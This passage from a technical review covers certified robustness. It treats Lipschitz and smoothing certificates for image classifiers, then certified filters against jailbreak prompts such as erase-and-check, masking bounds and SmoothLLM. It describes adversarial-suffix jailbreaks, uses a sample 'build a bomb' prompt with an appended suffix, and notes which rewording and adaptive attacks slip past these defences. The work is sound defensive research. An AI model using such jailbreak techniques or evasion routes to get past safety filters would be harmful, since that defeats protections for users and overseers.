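The √2 comes from the worst case, in which one score falls while the other rises by the same amount. If the scores as a whole move a distance of 1, each of the two moves by about 0.71 and the margin shrinks by 1.41. If L = 1 and the scores are 2.0 for "pedestrian" and 0.8 for "clear", the margin is 1.2 and the radius is 1.2/√2, or about 0.85. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this certificate needs only one pass through the network.

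The hard part is finding an L small enough to be useful. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid bound, but the bound is often very loose. For example, one layer might double its first input and halve its second, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer has constant 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

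Developers mostly avoid this slack by building networks from layers with Lipschitz constant 1. These layers usually use an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without changing its length. Adding a penalty to the training loss that pulls the weights towards orthogonality enforces the constraint only approximately. Developers can enforce it exactly by using a formula that turns any set of numbers into an orthogonal matrix, or an optimization method that moves only among orthogonal matrices.

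Training must also produce large margins, or the certificates will be correct but almost useless. Even a large margin guarantees no radius unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 but lost all of it within an l2 distance of about 0.07, while a network with constant 1 had a certified radius of 0.24.

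No classifier that uses two labels and always answers can be robust everywhere, because somewhere an image labelled "pedestrian" lies right next to one labelled "clear". GloRo, a 2021 design that both Brau and colleagues and Cullen and colleagues discuss, gives the classifier a third answer, "abstain", for images near the boundary. The abstention score is

second-highest score + √2 × L × ε

where ε is the radius that the developer wants to guarantee. If this exceeds the highest score, the classifier abstains. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, an image needs a margin of at least 0.71 to get a label. The street scene above passes with 1.2, while an image with a margin of 0.5 does not. As a result, any two images within 0.5 of each other either get the same label or at least one of them gets "abstain".

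The driving requirement must define how to treat "abstain". If only "yes" counts as a pedestrian, the condition is false whenever the classifier abstains, and the car may drive on. Counting "abstain" as "yes" is safer for pedestrians, but it makes the car brake whenever the image is close to the decision boundary.

### Architecture, training and computation

Smoothing also gives a kind of Lipschitz bound. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of the share of votes for a label changes by at most 1/σ per unit of l2 distance. This constant is known in advance because it comes from the noise, so smoothing works with any architecture.

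| | Randomized smoothing | Interval and linear bounds | Global Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Any | Only layers with workable bounds | Layers with a known, small constant |
| Training | The classifier must cope with noise, or have a denoiser in front | An extra loss term for narrow bounds | Constrained weights and a loss that favours large margins |
| Computation per certificate | Typically 10,000 to 100,000 passes | Bounds through every layer, with time and memory that grow with the network | One pass |
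| Guarantee | Holds with a stated probability, such as 99.9% | Certain | Certain |

The guarantees in the last two columns depend on the software performing the arithmetic correctly. The stated probability for smoothing applies to each certificate separately, so among 1,000 certified images an operator should expect up to one radius that is too large.

The methods in the last two columns are hard to apply to large transformers, the networks behind most language models and many image classifiers. Their attention layers compare pieces of the input by multiplying one by another. A product of two changing quantities has no fixed maximum rate of change, as with x², whose slope keeps growing with x. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant. Multiplication also widens intervals. If two values each lie between 0.8 and 1.2, their product lies between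 0.64 and 1.44, so a range that extended 20% either side of 1 now extends 36% below it and 44% above.

Researchers have replaced the dot products in transformer attention with squared distances or other functions that have a Lipschitz constant, but the bound for squared distances gets worse as the input gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with Lipschitz certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

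Smoothing avoids the problem because it only counts a transformer's answers on noisy copies of the input. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies a transformer with 305 million parameters on ImageNet, behind a denoiser with 552 million. It uses 10,000 noisy copies of each image, and each copy must pass through both networks. The original smoothing method uses one noise level for all images, and raising that level allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. The paper instead varies the noise level between images, which gave strong results at both small and large radii.

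### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) obtain the best deterministic results in *LipNeXt*, using networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and up to 2 billion parameters. The design borrows from transformers but has no attention. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, it shifts some of the values by one position, which leaves the l2 norm unchanged. Training searches only over orthogonal weight matrices, using fast approximations and correcting the accumulated error after each pass through the training data. Brau and colleagues warn that LipNeXt's low-precision arithmetic makes the Lipschitz constant, and hence the certificate, depend on the numerical accuracy of the whole computation.

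*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) has the strongest recent results for smoothing. It builds on an earlier method that puts a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The diffusion model estimates some of the noise incorrectly, which leaves distortions that the classifier was not trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for noise that leads to especially damaging distortions, then train the classifier on the denoised images. This adversarial training increases the winning class's share of the vote, which enlarges the radius that smoothing can certify.

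All radii in the table are l2.

| Images | Method | Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| | | 0.28 | 68.6% | 92.7% |
| | | 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.25 | 69.6% | 75.2% |
| | | 0.5 | 62.8% | 75.2% |
| | | 1.0 | 46.6% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
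| | | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.5 | 74% | 79% |
| | | 1.0 | 64% | 79% |
| | | 2.0 | 40% | 68% |
| | | 3.0 | 29% | 68% |

On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing certifies almost three times as many images as the Lipschitz network. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Hedayatnia and colleagues started from a pretrained classifier and a large pretrained denoiser, while Hu and colleagues added no generated images to their ImageNet training data. The smoothing scores are also based on only 100 images, so a score of 74% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Hedayatnia and colleagues' six-point lead over the previous best method at radius 0.5 may therefore be due to sampling error, but the gap between smoothing and the Lipschitz network is too wide for sampling error to explain.

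The comparison is closer on CIFAR-10. Smoothing certifies more images at a radius of 0.42, since the 62.8% it certifies at 0.5 are also certified at any smaller radius, but the Lipschitz network is far more accurate on unaltered images. Hedayatnia and colleagues restricted this comparison to an older type of base classifier, and a smoothing method from 2019 still beats theirs at radii of 0.25 and 0.5, certifying 74.9% and 63.4% of images.

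Progress on ImageNet has been substantial. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1, using a separately trained network for each radius. The best score at radius 1 for earlier Lipschitz networks in Hu and colleagues' comparison was 14.2%. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, larger networks lost certified accuracy until Hu and colleagues added generated images to the training data. More data has diminishing returns, though. Brau and colleagues cite a finding by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

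*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures in the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes. On CIFAR-10 at radius 3, it reports 81.0%, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. It gets these figures by passing the noise through a linear approximation of the network. A radius computed this way is proven only if it also accounts for the approximation error, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

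An l2 certificate also implies an l-infinity certificate, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) attributes leading l-infinity results to this conversion. But the converted radius is small. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, an l2 radius of 1 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only about 0.0026, which is less than one step on the 0 to 255 colour scale.

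CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers give one label to a whole photograph, but driving requires locating pedestrians within it. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) moves closer to this with a Lipschitz version of DeepLabV3, a network that assigns a class to every pixel. It demonstrates the certificates in a safety-critical scenario, although Brau and colleagues describe the work as an application to medical images. For driving, Hu and colleagues point to COMMIT (2025), which certifies systems that combine several sensors. Its threat model consists of "semantic" attacks, which meaningfully change a scene's content instead of slightly changing each pixel.

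## Erase-and-check: a certified filter for harmful prompts

The certificates for images cover small numerical changes, but attackers have no reason to keep their changes to a prompt small. A common attack appends a string of nonsense to an unchanged harmful request. The string can be longer than the request, and any human reader would notice it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which 20 such tokens cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful prompts to 16%.

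The weakness of this attack is that it leaves the original request in the prompt, word for word. Kumar and colleagues designed erase-and-check, which looks for the request by deleting tokens and checking what is left. They describe it as the first defence against such prompts with a certified guarantee. The Conference on Language Modeling accepted a version of their paper in 2024.

### The algorithm on a short prompt

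Erase-and-check needs a base classifier, which can be any harm classifier, and a maximum number of tokens to erase, d. In its simplest form it assumes that attackers add tokens only at the end of a prompt:

1. Run the base classifier on the whole prompt. If the label is "harmful", block the prompt and stop.
2. Erase the last token and run the base classifier on the remainder. If the label is "harmful", block the prompt and stop.
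3. Repeat step 2 until d tokens are gone.
4. If the base classifier has labelled everything "safe", let the prompt through.

Suppose an attacker appends "lamp seven oblique" to the request "How do I build a bomb". In this invented example, every word is one token and d is 5.

| Tokens erased | Text checked | Base classifier's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | How do I build a bomb lamp seven oblique | safe |
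| 1 | How do I build a bomb lamp seven | safe |
| 2 | How do I build a bomb lamp | safe |
| 3 | How do I build a bomb | harmful |

The nonsense fools the base classifier in the first three checks, but the fourth check is on the bare request, so the procedure blocks the prompt. A safe prompt never triggers this early stop and goes through all d + 1 checks, so ordinary users wait the longest.

### Why the certificate holds

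Write P for a harmful prompt and α for the tokens that the attacker appends. The proof takes four steps:

1. The attacker submits P + α, where α has at most d tokens.
2. The procedure erases 1, 2, 3 and so on up to d tokens from the end, so at some point it erases exactly as many tokens as α contains.
3. The remainder at that point is P.
4. If the base classifier labels P harmful, the procedure blocks P + α, whatever labels the other remainders get.

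This argument uses only the length of α, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker knows every weight of the base classifier and tries every possible string of up to d tokens. The image certificates had to bound a network's behaviour on untested inputs. Erase-and-check runs the classifier on the harmful prompt without α, so it needs no noise, intervals or Lipschitz constant, and it works with a proprietary model that the operator can access only over the internet.

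Averaging over a set of harmful prompts gives the theorem:

share of attacked prompts that erase-and-check blocks ≥ share of unaltered prompts that the base classifier labels harmful

The theorem also holds for a base classifier whose answers vary from run to run. If the classifier labels P harmful with probability 0.9, erase-and-check blocks P + α with probability at least 0.9.

An operator can therefore find the certified detection rate without running any attack, by measuring the share of ordinary harmful prompts that the base classifier flags. The rate is the same for every d, whereas certified accuracy on images falls as the radius grows. An operator could set d to the full length of each prompt to cover suffixes of any length, which would take about one check per token.

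Erase-and-check can block safe prompts that begin with a harmful request. "How do I build a bomb shelter" consists of a harmful request and a one-token suffix, and the theorem also applies to suffixes that change the meaning. If the base classifier correctly labels "How do I build a bomb" as harmful, erase-and-check will also block the question about the shelter. A better base classifier cannot remove this false positive.

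### Suffixes, insertions and infusions

Attackers can also put their tokens at the start of a prompt or in the middle. Kumar and colleagues handle this by erasing more combinations of tokens. In insertion mode, the procedure erases every unbroken block of up to d tokens. In infusion mode, it erases every set of up to d tokens, adjacent or not. The same proof applies because the attacker's tokens are always one of the sets the procedure erases.

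The number of checks, however, rises steeply. Here n is the number of tokens in the submitted prompt, including the attacker's.

| Mode | Where the attacker may add tokens | Growth in checks | Remainders for n = 20, d = 6 | Remainders for n = 200, d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | At the end | d | 6 | 6 |
| Insertion | In one block, anywhere | nd | 105 | 1,185 |
| Infusion | Anywhere | n to the power d | 60,459 | about 85 billion |

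If the attacker may insert k separate blocks, the number of checks grows as (nd)^k. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered single tokens through a prompt. They included infusion to show that the method could cover one if it appeared.

In every mode, the certificate covers only attacks that add tokens. If an attacker replaces or deletes a word of the request, erasing tokens cannot recover the original, and the guarantee then depends on whether the base classifier recognizes the reworded request. Kumar and colleagues list certificates for changes within the request as future work.

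### Detection with Llama 2 and DistilBERT

One of the two base classifiers tested was Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. It was instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful", and to choose "not harmful" when a request is unclear or incomplete. This makes sense because erase-and-check produces many incomplete sentences.

The other is DistilBERT, a lighter version of BERT from 2019, which they trained on 400 harmful and 400 safe prompts. The harmful ones came from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests compiled by the developers of the GCG attack. ChatGPT wrote the safe ones, on subjects such as solar energy and Marie Curie. The training data also included shortened versions of the safe prompts, labeled "safe", so that the classifier would learn to pass fragments. If the bomb shelter question had been among them, the classifier could have learned that "How do I build a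 bomb" is safe, which would have lowered the certified detection rate. The training data did not include shortened harmful prompts, since a fragment of a harmful request may not be harmful.

Llama 2 classified 92% of the 520 AdvBench prompts as harmful, a rate averaged over 60,000 runs because its answers vary. DistilBERT detected all 120 of the AdvBench prompts held out from its training. By the theorem, 92% and 100% are also the certified detection rates in all three modes. Without erase-and-check, a 12-token GCG suffix reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

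The 100% may overstate the classifier's accuracy. A classifier that misses one harmful prompt in 40 would still get 120 out of 120 about 5% of the time. The test prompts also came from the same collection as the training prompts, and Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) note in *JailbreakBench* that many collections of harmful requests contain duplicates. In addition, "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb" and "Describe the life and contributions of Marie Curie" differ in much more than harmfulness. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that harm classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations relied on trigger words and instruction-like phrasing, and failed badly on data with those cues removed. A small text classifier trained on AdvBench could easily have the same fault.

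The figure might be lower on other datasets. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained small harm classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The classifiers' F1 score, which combines misses and false positives, was 99% on one dataset but 83% and 84% on two others. In *DecipherGuard* (2025), the two best existing filters caught 81.64% and 76.64% of undisguised harmful prompts. With the better one as the base classifier, the certified detection rate on those prompts would be about 82%.

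### The errors that remain

The certificate doesn't cover harmful prompts that the base classifier misses. For Llama 2, these make up 8% of AdvBench, or about 42 of the 520 prompts. Erase-and-check may still block some of them, because the base classifier might flag a shortened version, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the method is ineffective for this 8%.

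A user who has one of those prompts doesn't need a suffix. More generally, the theorem lets us assess robustness to every possible suffix by measuring how well the base classifier recognizes plain harmful requests. This is much simpler, but the theorem offers no protection against rewording.

The certificate also covers only harmful prompts, so it doesn't guarantee that safe prompts will pass. Kumar and colleagues see no need to certify safe prompts, because a user is unlikely to disguise a safe prompt as a harmful one. This argument is convincing for someone typing into a chat window, but less so for an assistant that reads emails or web pages, where a stranger could add a harmful sentence to get the user's whole input blocked.

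### Safe prompts and running time

With no certificate for safe prompts, Kumar and colleagues had to measure how many got through. In suffix mode with up to 20 tokens erased, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of them and the DistilBERT version 98%. These are DistilBERT's results in the more general modes, on 120 safe prompts and a single A100 graphics processor:

| Mode | Most tokens erased | Safe prompts passed | Seconds per prompt |
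|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 |
| Insertion | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| Infusion | 2 | 100% | 0.32 |
| Infusion | 4 | 100% | 4.59 |
| Infusion | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 |

Llama 2 did much worse than DistilBERT in these modes. It was up to 40 times slower for insertions, and its accuracy on safe prompts fell faster as d increased, since every extra check can produce a false positive. DistilBERT's accuracy probably fell more slowly because its training data included shortened safe prompts. Kumar and colleagues stopped at 12 erased tokens for insertions and 3 for infusions.

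All these times are for very short safe prompts, which averaged about 14 tokens and had at most 30. Going from 10 to 30 erased tokens added almost nothing to the insertion time because most prompts had no tokens left to erase. For infusion at d = 6, a 14-token prompt has 6,475 remainders and a 30-token prompt has 768,211. At 10,000 checks per second, the same procedure would take more than three months for a 200-token prompt.

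Kumar and colleagues say the main limitation is running time, followed by lower accuracy on safe prompts as d increases. A trained classifier such as DistilBERT reduces both problems, but infusion mode remains impractical for long additions. Suffix mode is practical on prompts of any length, so an operator is likely to use it and get a certificate for only the narrowest of the three threat models.

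### Comparison with a majority vote

Randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies that works well for images, is an obvious alternative. Kumar and colleagues adapted it to suffixes by treating erasure as the noise. Their smoothed version checks the same texts as erase-and-check but blocks the prompt only if a majority of them are harmful. They then proved a limit on the longest suffix that this version could certify:

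longest suffix ≤ the smaller of s − 1 and d/2 (rounded down)

Here s is the number of texts that the base classifier labels harmful when the procedure runs on the clean prompt. Each token of a suffix adds one text containing attacker tokens to the vote and removes one shortened version of the clean prompt. In the worst case, the base classifier labels every text containing attacker tokens "safe". An attacker could therefore control most of the votes with a suffix longer than d/2 tokens.

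The limit of s − 1 is often tighter, because a harmful request stops looking harmful after a few deletions, such as when only "How do I build a" is left. If d is 20 and the base classifier flags only 4 of the texts for the clean prompt, the vote can certify suffixes of at most 3 tokens, while erase-and-check certifies suffixes of up to 20. On 50 AdvBench prompts, even this best case for smoothing was well below erase-and-check at useful suffix lengths.

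Erase-and-check has the advantage over smoothing by erasure because it protects only the label "harmful" and so needs just one correct answer, while smoothing protects both labels equally and needs a majority. The comparison doesn't extend to other kinds of random change, which have different limits.

### Faster versions without a certificate

Kumar and colleagues also propose three shortcuts, all of which give up the guarantee. They tested them with DistilBERT on harmful prompts with GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens:

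- RandEC checks a random sample of the remainders. With 30% of them, it caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each.
- GreedyEC repeatedly deletes whichever token raises the harm score most. After nine deletions it caught more than 94%, in under 0.06 seconds, and it blocked fewer than 4% of safe prompts.
- GradEC uses the classifier's gradients to choose which tokens to erase. It caught 76% after 100 rounds, in under 0.4 seconds.

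RandEC's result is better than one would expect from a 30% sample, which contains the exact original request only 30% of the time. Presumably the base classifier also flags many requests that are missing a word or still include a token or two of the suffix. However, all three tests used suffixes optimized against DistilBERT alone. An attacker who accounted for the erasing might do much better, as Chen and colleagues found for other prompt defences.

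### Later tests

Llama 2 and DistilBERT are both old now. The theorem holds for any base classifier that replaces them, but anyone who uses a newer one has to measure its detection rate and false positives again.

Researchers have since used erase-and-check mostly as a baseline. Chao and colleagues included it among the defences in their 2024 benchmark and judged it the most solid of them, although some attacks still succeeded. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested it on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes safe requests resembling harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 8.0% of the safe requests without a defence and 46.8% with erase-and-check. For Qwen3.5-4B, refusals of safe requests rose only from 2.4% to 2.8%. Erase-and-check also increased total response time by 41% for the Llama model and 19% for Qwen. The 97% and 98% that Kumar and colleagues measured on encyclopedia-style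 questions therefore don't hold for every model and every kind of safe prompt.

Mia and colleagues also ran nine attacks against the Llama model, and erase-and-check reduced their average success rate from 34% to 21%. The GCG suffixes that inspired the method did not contribute to this reduction, because they already failed every time against the undefended model. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that rewrite or disguise the whole request, which the certificate was not designed to cover. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports a similar result for fluent prompts whose harm lies in their meaning as a whole, where erasing more tokens did not reduce the attacks' success rate.

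Mia and colleagues also tested the Llama model as an agent that plans and uses tools. Under an attack on its planning, erase-and-check lowered the share of harmful final responses from 11.5% to 1.9%, but about 90% of the plans were still unsafe. A certificate for the prompt does not cover the steps an agent takes afterwards.

Newer work on guarantees for prompts has also explored other methods. For example, *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) returns to smoothing, which can randomly change a prompt instead of exhaustively searching for the attacker's tokens.

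## Certificates from random changes to the prompt

Erase-and-check covers attackers who add tokens to a harmful request, but not those who replace some of its tokens. Randomized smoothing, which certifies images by averaging over noisy copies, can cover replacements too. For text, the noise comes from randomly hiding tokens or swapping them for others. The harm classifier scores many of these altered copies, and the filter blocks the prompt if the average score reaches a threshold. The certificate is a lower bound on this average for every prompt that differs from the original in at most d tokens.

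### Early certificates for word substitutions

The first certificates for text covered synonym substitutions. A method from 2019 used interval bound propagation, with each word ranging over a list of permitted substitutes. Chen and colleagues note that such methods are hard to scale to large models. In 2020 another group swapped words for random synonyms and averaged the results, which works with any model but covers only attackers who stay within the synonym lists. That threat model is reasonable for film reviews, where a synonym shouldn't change the verdict, but someone trying to get a harmful request past a filter has no reason to use only synonyms.

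RanMASK (2021) hides a random selection of words instead, so its certificate covers replacement by any word. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to an earlier defence for images that removed random pixels. Missing words make the text harder to classify, so SelfDenoise (2024) has a language model fill the gaps before the classifier sees the text.

### The masking bound

Chen and colleagues apply masking to harm classifiers. They hide each token independently with probability β, the masking rate. Write pA for the average score of the original prompt x, on a scale where 1 means harmful. An attacker now replaces d tokens of x, which gives a prompt x′ with an average score of p_adv. To see how far apart the two averages can be, apply the same random mask to both prompts:

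1. With probability β^d, the mask hides all d replaced positions. The two masked prompts are then identical and get the same score.
2. With probability 1 − β^d, at least one replaced position stays visible. At worst, the classifier gives the copy of x a score of 1 and the copy of x′ a score of 0.
3. The average can therefore fall by at most 1 − β^d.

This gives

p_adv ≥ pA − (1 − β^d)

If the right-hand side is at or above the threshold, the filter still blocks x′, no matter which d tokens the attacker replaced or what the new tokens are.

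In the best possible case, pA = 1, a threshold of 0.5 and β = 0.9 give a certified radius of 6. Replacing six tokens leaves an average of at least 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, but with seven the bound falls to 0.48. Certifying 20 tokens requires β²⁰ to be at least 0.5, which means a masking rate of about 97%. A 30-token prompt would then have one unmasked token on average.

Heavy masking lowers pA, so no harm classifier is likely to reach pA = 1 on what remains of the prompt. At β = 0.9, the certified radius drops to 4 if pA is 0.9 and to 1 if pA is 0.6.

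Chen and colleagues put a limit on this with a quantity K, the smallest number of tokens whose removal takes the harmful meaning out of a request. If the mask hides all K of them, a classifier that goes by meaning should give a score of 0. This happens with probability β^K, so pA can be at most 1 − β^K. Putting this into the masking bound shows that a radius of d requires

β^d − β^K ≥ threshold

The six-token certificate above would therefore need a request with K of at least 33. If K is 3, no masking rate certifies even one replaced token at a threshold of 0.5, because β − β³ never exceeds 0.385. Chen and colleagues annotated the requests in AdvBench, the collection on which Kumar and colleagues tested erase-and-check, and found an average K of about 3.1. Certifying requests with such a small K requires a much lower threshold.

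### The worst classifier as a knapsack problem

The masking bound is the best possible from pA alone, even though step 2 assumes the worst about every copy with a replaced token in view. Chen and colleagues show this by treating the search for the worst possible classifier as a knapsack problem, which involves filling a bag of fixed capacity with items that each have a weight and a value.

The items are all the altered copies z that the random changes could produce. The weight of z is the probability of producing it from x, and its value is the probability of producing it from x′. A classifier picks items by labelling them harmful, and a score between 0 and 1 picks a fraction of an item. The chosen weights must add up to pA, because that is the average measured on x. Their total value is then the average on x′, and the worst classifier makes it as small as possible. The solution is to take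 the items with the lowest ratio of value to weight first and stop when the bag is full. (The proof for Gaussian noise on images orders noisy copies by the same ratio.)

With masking, the ratio is either 0 or 1. It is 0 if a copy shows an original token at a replaced position, because that copy cannot have come from x′. It is 1 if all the replaced positions are hidden, because the copy is then equally likely to come from either prompt. Suppose β = 0.9, d = 2 and pA = 0.95. The copies with ratio 0 have a total probability of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 under the original prompt, and in the worst case all of them count toward pA. The remaining 0.76 of pA must come from copies with ratio 1, so p_adv is 0.76, which equals the masking bound.

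A classifier that makes these choices scores 0.95 on x and 0.76 on x′, so a proof that guaranteed a score above 0.76 on x′ would be wrong for this classifier. Such classifiers are plausible. For example, a keyword filter that flags a copy only when the word "bomb" is visible has pA = 1 − β on a request that contains the word once, and an attacker who replaces that word lowers the average to 0, which is the lowest value the bound allows.

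A better bound requires more information about the classifier. If the classifier gives only scores of 0 and 1, the problem becomes a 0-1 knapsack, where no item can be split. This can give a slightly better bound, but finding it may take exponentially more computation, and Chen and colleagues report only results that use the fractional version. They also suggest measuring the average score on several related prompts, since each measurement would rule out some of the strange classifiers that are consistent with pA alone. Nobody has yet found a fast way to compute the resulting bound for these kinds of noise.

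### Replacing tokens instead of hiding them

With the second kind of noise, each token has a probability β of being replaced by a different token chosen at random from the vocabulary. Any text can now arise from either prompt, so no item in the knapsack has a value of exactly zero. Chen and colleagues group the copies by two counts, the number of replaced positions where the copy differs from x and the number where it differs from x′. All copies in a group have the same ratio, so the calculation covers a modest number of groups instead of every possible text.

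Random replacement improves only slightly on masking. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and β = 0.25, a copy that shows the original token at a position where x and x′ differ is about 150,000 times more likely to come from x than from x′. The worst-case classifier can therefore count such copies toward pA while adding almost nothing to the same class's probability on x′. Chen and colleagues prove that, for the same pA and any β up to 1 − 1/(vocabulary size), replacement never certifies a smaller radius than masking does, and that the two radii converge as the vocabulary grows. In practice pA may well differ between the two methods, because a classifier can probably handle an obvious gap better than a random word that it might treat as part of the prompt.

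If pA were exactly 1 under random replacement, the certificate would cover every prompt of the same length as x, however much of it the attacker replaced. Random replacement has some chance of turning x into any text of that length, so an average of 1 means that the classifier labels every such text harmful. The filter would therefore block every prompt of that length, including harmless ones.

### Certified radii for harm classifiers

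Chen and colleagues instructed four language models to act as harm classifiers and computed certificates for 50 AdvBench requests. Here an attacker may replace tokens anywhere in the prompt, and β is 0.1:

| Base classifier | Average radius, masking | Average radius, replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

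The threshold behind these figures is 0.000046, so the filter blocks a prompt if the classifier labels more than about one altered copy in 22,000 harmful. With this threshold and β = 0.1, the masking bound requires pA to be just over 99% for a radius of 2, which a good classifier can manage when it sees nine tokens in ten. With a threshold of 0.1, even a radius of 1 would require pA to be exactly 1, which no finite sample can establish, and a threshold of 0.5 would require an impossible 1.4. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on six representative set-ups, raising the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the average radius to zero for both kinds of noise.

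They calibrated the low threshold on harmless prompts from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, and don't claim that it gives a known false-positive rate elsewhere. The low threshold also requires many samples. They used a million altered copies of each request to bound pA with 99% confidence, and estimate that using 10,000 would have reduced the average radius for masking from 1.64 to 1.39. A filter in daily use would also need many samples. To show with the same confidence that a safe prompt is below the threshold, it would need about 100,000 copies, with none labeled harmful.

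A radius of two tokens is close to the largest that would make sense for these requests. Replacing the K tokens that carry the harm makes a prompt harmless, so a classifier that labels all the neighbours correctly can have a radius of at most K − 1. Chen and colleagues estimate this limit at 2.12 on average. For "How do I build a bomb", it is arguably zero, because a radius of one would guarantee that the filter also blocks "How do I build a shed".

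On longer prompts, the certified radii are well below the estimated limit. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.6 tokens, but the average certified radius for Llama-3-8B with masking at β = 0.25 was 6.84. With that masking rate and threshold, the radius cannot exceed 7, however good the classifier is, because 0.25⁸ is below the threshold.

The other main result, an average radius of 6.41 tokens for Llama-3-8B with random replacement, comes from a set-up meant to resemble suffix attacks. The procedure keeps the first ten tokens of the request unchanged, appends 20 copies of a padding string and applies random changes at β = 0.25 to everything after the tenth token, with the same threshold as before. The radius counts replacements within this padded region, so it does not mean that an attacker can append any six tokens without effect. Chen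 and colleagues caution against comparing it directly with erase-and-check, whose certificate covers appended tokens.

Stronger noise increases the radius to 11.47 at β = 0.5 and to infinity at β = 1. At β = 1, the noise destroys everything after the tenth token, so the label depends only on the first ten. Even a short suffix that made the request harmless would not change the label.

None of these certificates covers insertions or deletions, because the radius compares prompts position by position.

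### SmoothLLM and votes over responses

Random changes can also protect the language model directly, without a harm classifier in front of it. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, propose the following procedure:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly alter a fixed percentage of the characters in each.
2. Have the language model respond to every copy.
3. Have a judge decide whether each response is harmful.
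4. If more than half of the responses are harmful, return one of those. Otherwise return a harmless one.

Robey and colleagues found that altering 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%. For their guarantee, they assume that a suffix is "k-unstable", which means that the attack fails if k or more of its characters change and succeeds otherwise. The chance that one altered copy of the prompt gets a harmless response is then the chance that at least k of the changed characters fall in the suffix. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, of which 100 are the suffix, and k is 6. Altering 10% of the prompt changes 24 characters, and the probability that at least six of them fall in the suffix is about 98%. A majority vote over several copies raises the chance of a harmless response further.

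Unlike the masking bound, this guarantee concerns the model's response instead of a classifier's label, and it applies only to attacks that behave as assumed. It also assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct. If the judge is another language model or a trained classifier, the guarantee again depends on how a learned model classifies harm.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that it fails. As more characters change, the attack's success rate decays gradually instead of dropping to zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, they fit the curve

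success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which never goes below 1.3%. They replace Robey and colleagues' assumption with a weaker one, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more characters of the suffix have changed. From the curve, ε = 5% requires k = 6. In the 240-character example, the chance of a harmless response to one copy is then at least 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies for a target of 95%, though by their formula two copies would already give 99.5%.

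That last figure is doubtful because the formula needs an ε that holds for each suffix separately, while the curve is an average over many suffixes. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives the changes 5% of the time, in which case voting helps enormously. It could also mean that one suffix in 20 nearly always survives, and adding more copies wouldn't stop that suffix. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence, but an attacker who knew about it could search for suffixes that survive the changes.

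Chen and colleagues avoid such assumptions by applying SmoothLLM's character changes to the input of a harm classifier and measuring pA for each prompt. With GPT-4o, the certificates cover an average of 3.84 replaced characters, which is less than one ordinary word.

### Later methods

CluCERT certifies robustness to word substitutions. Wang and colleagues first use a language model to shorten the input to its most important words. They then make 1,000 copies, replacing random words with synonyms, group the copies by meaning, keep only the largest group and take a vote. With GPT-3.5 as the base classifier, they report average radii of 1.58 words for film reviews, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. They did not certify harm labels.

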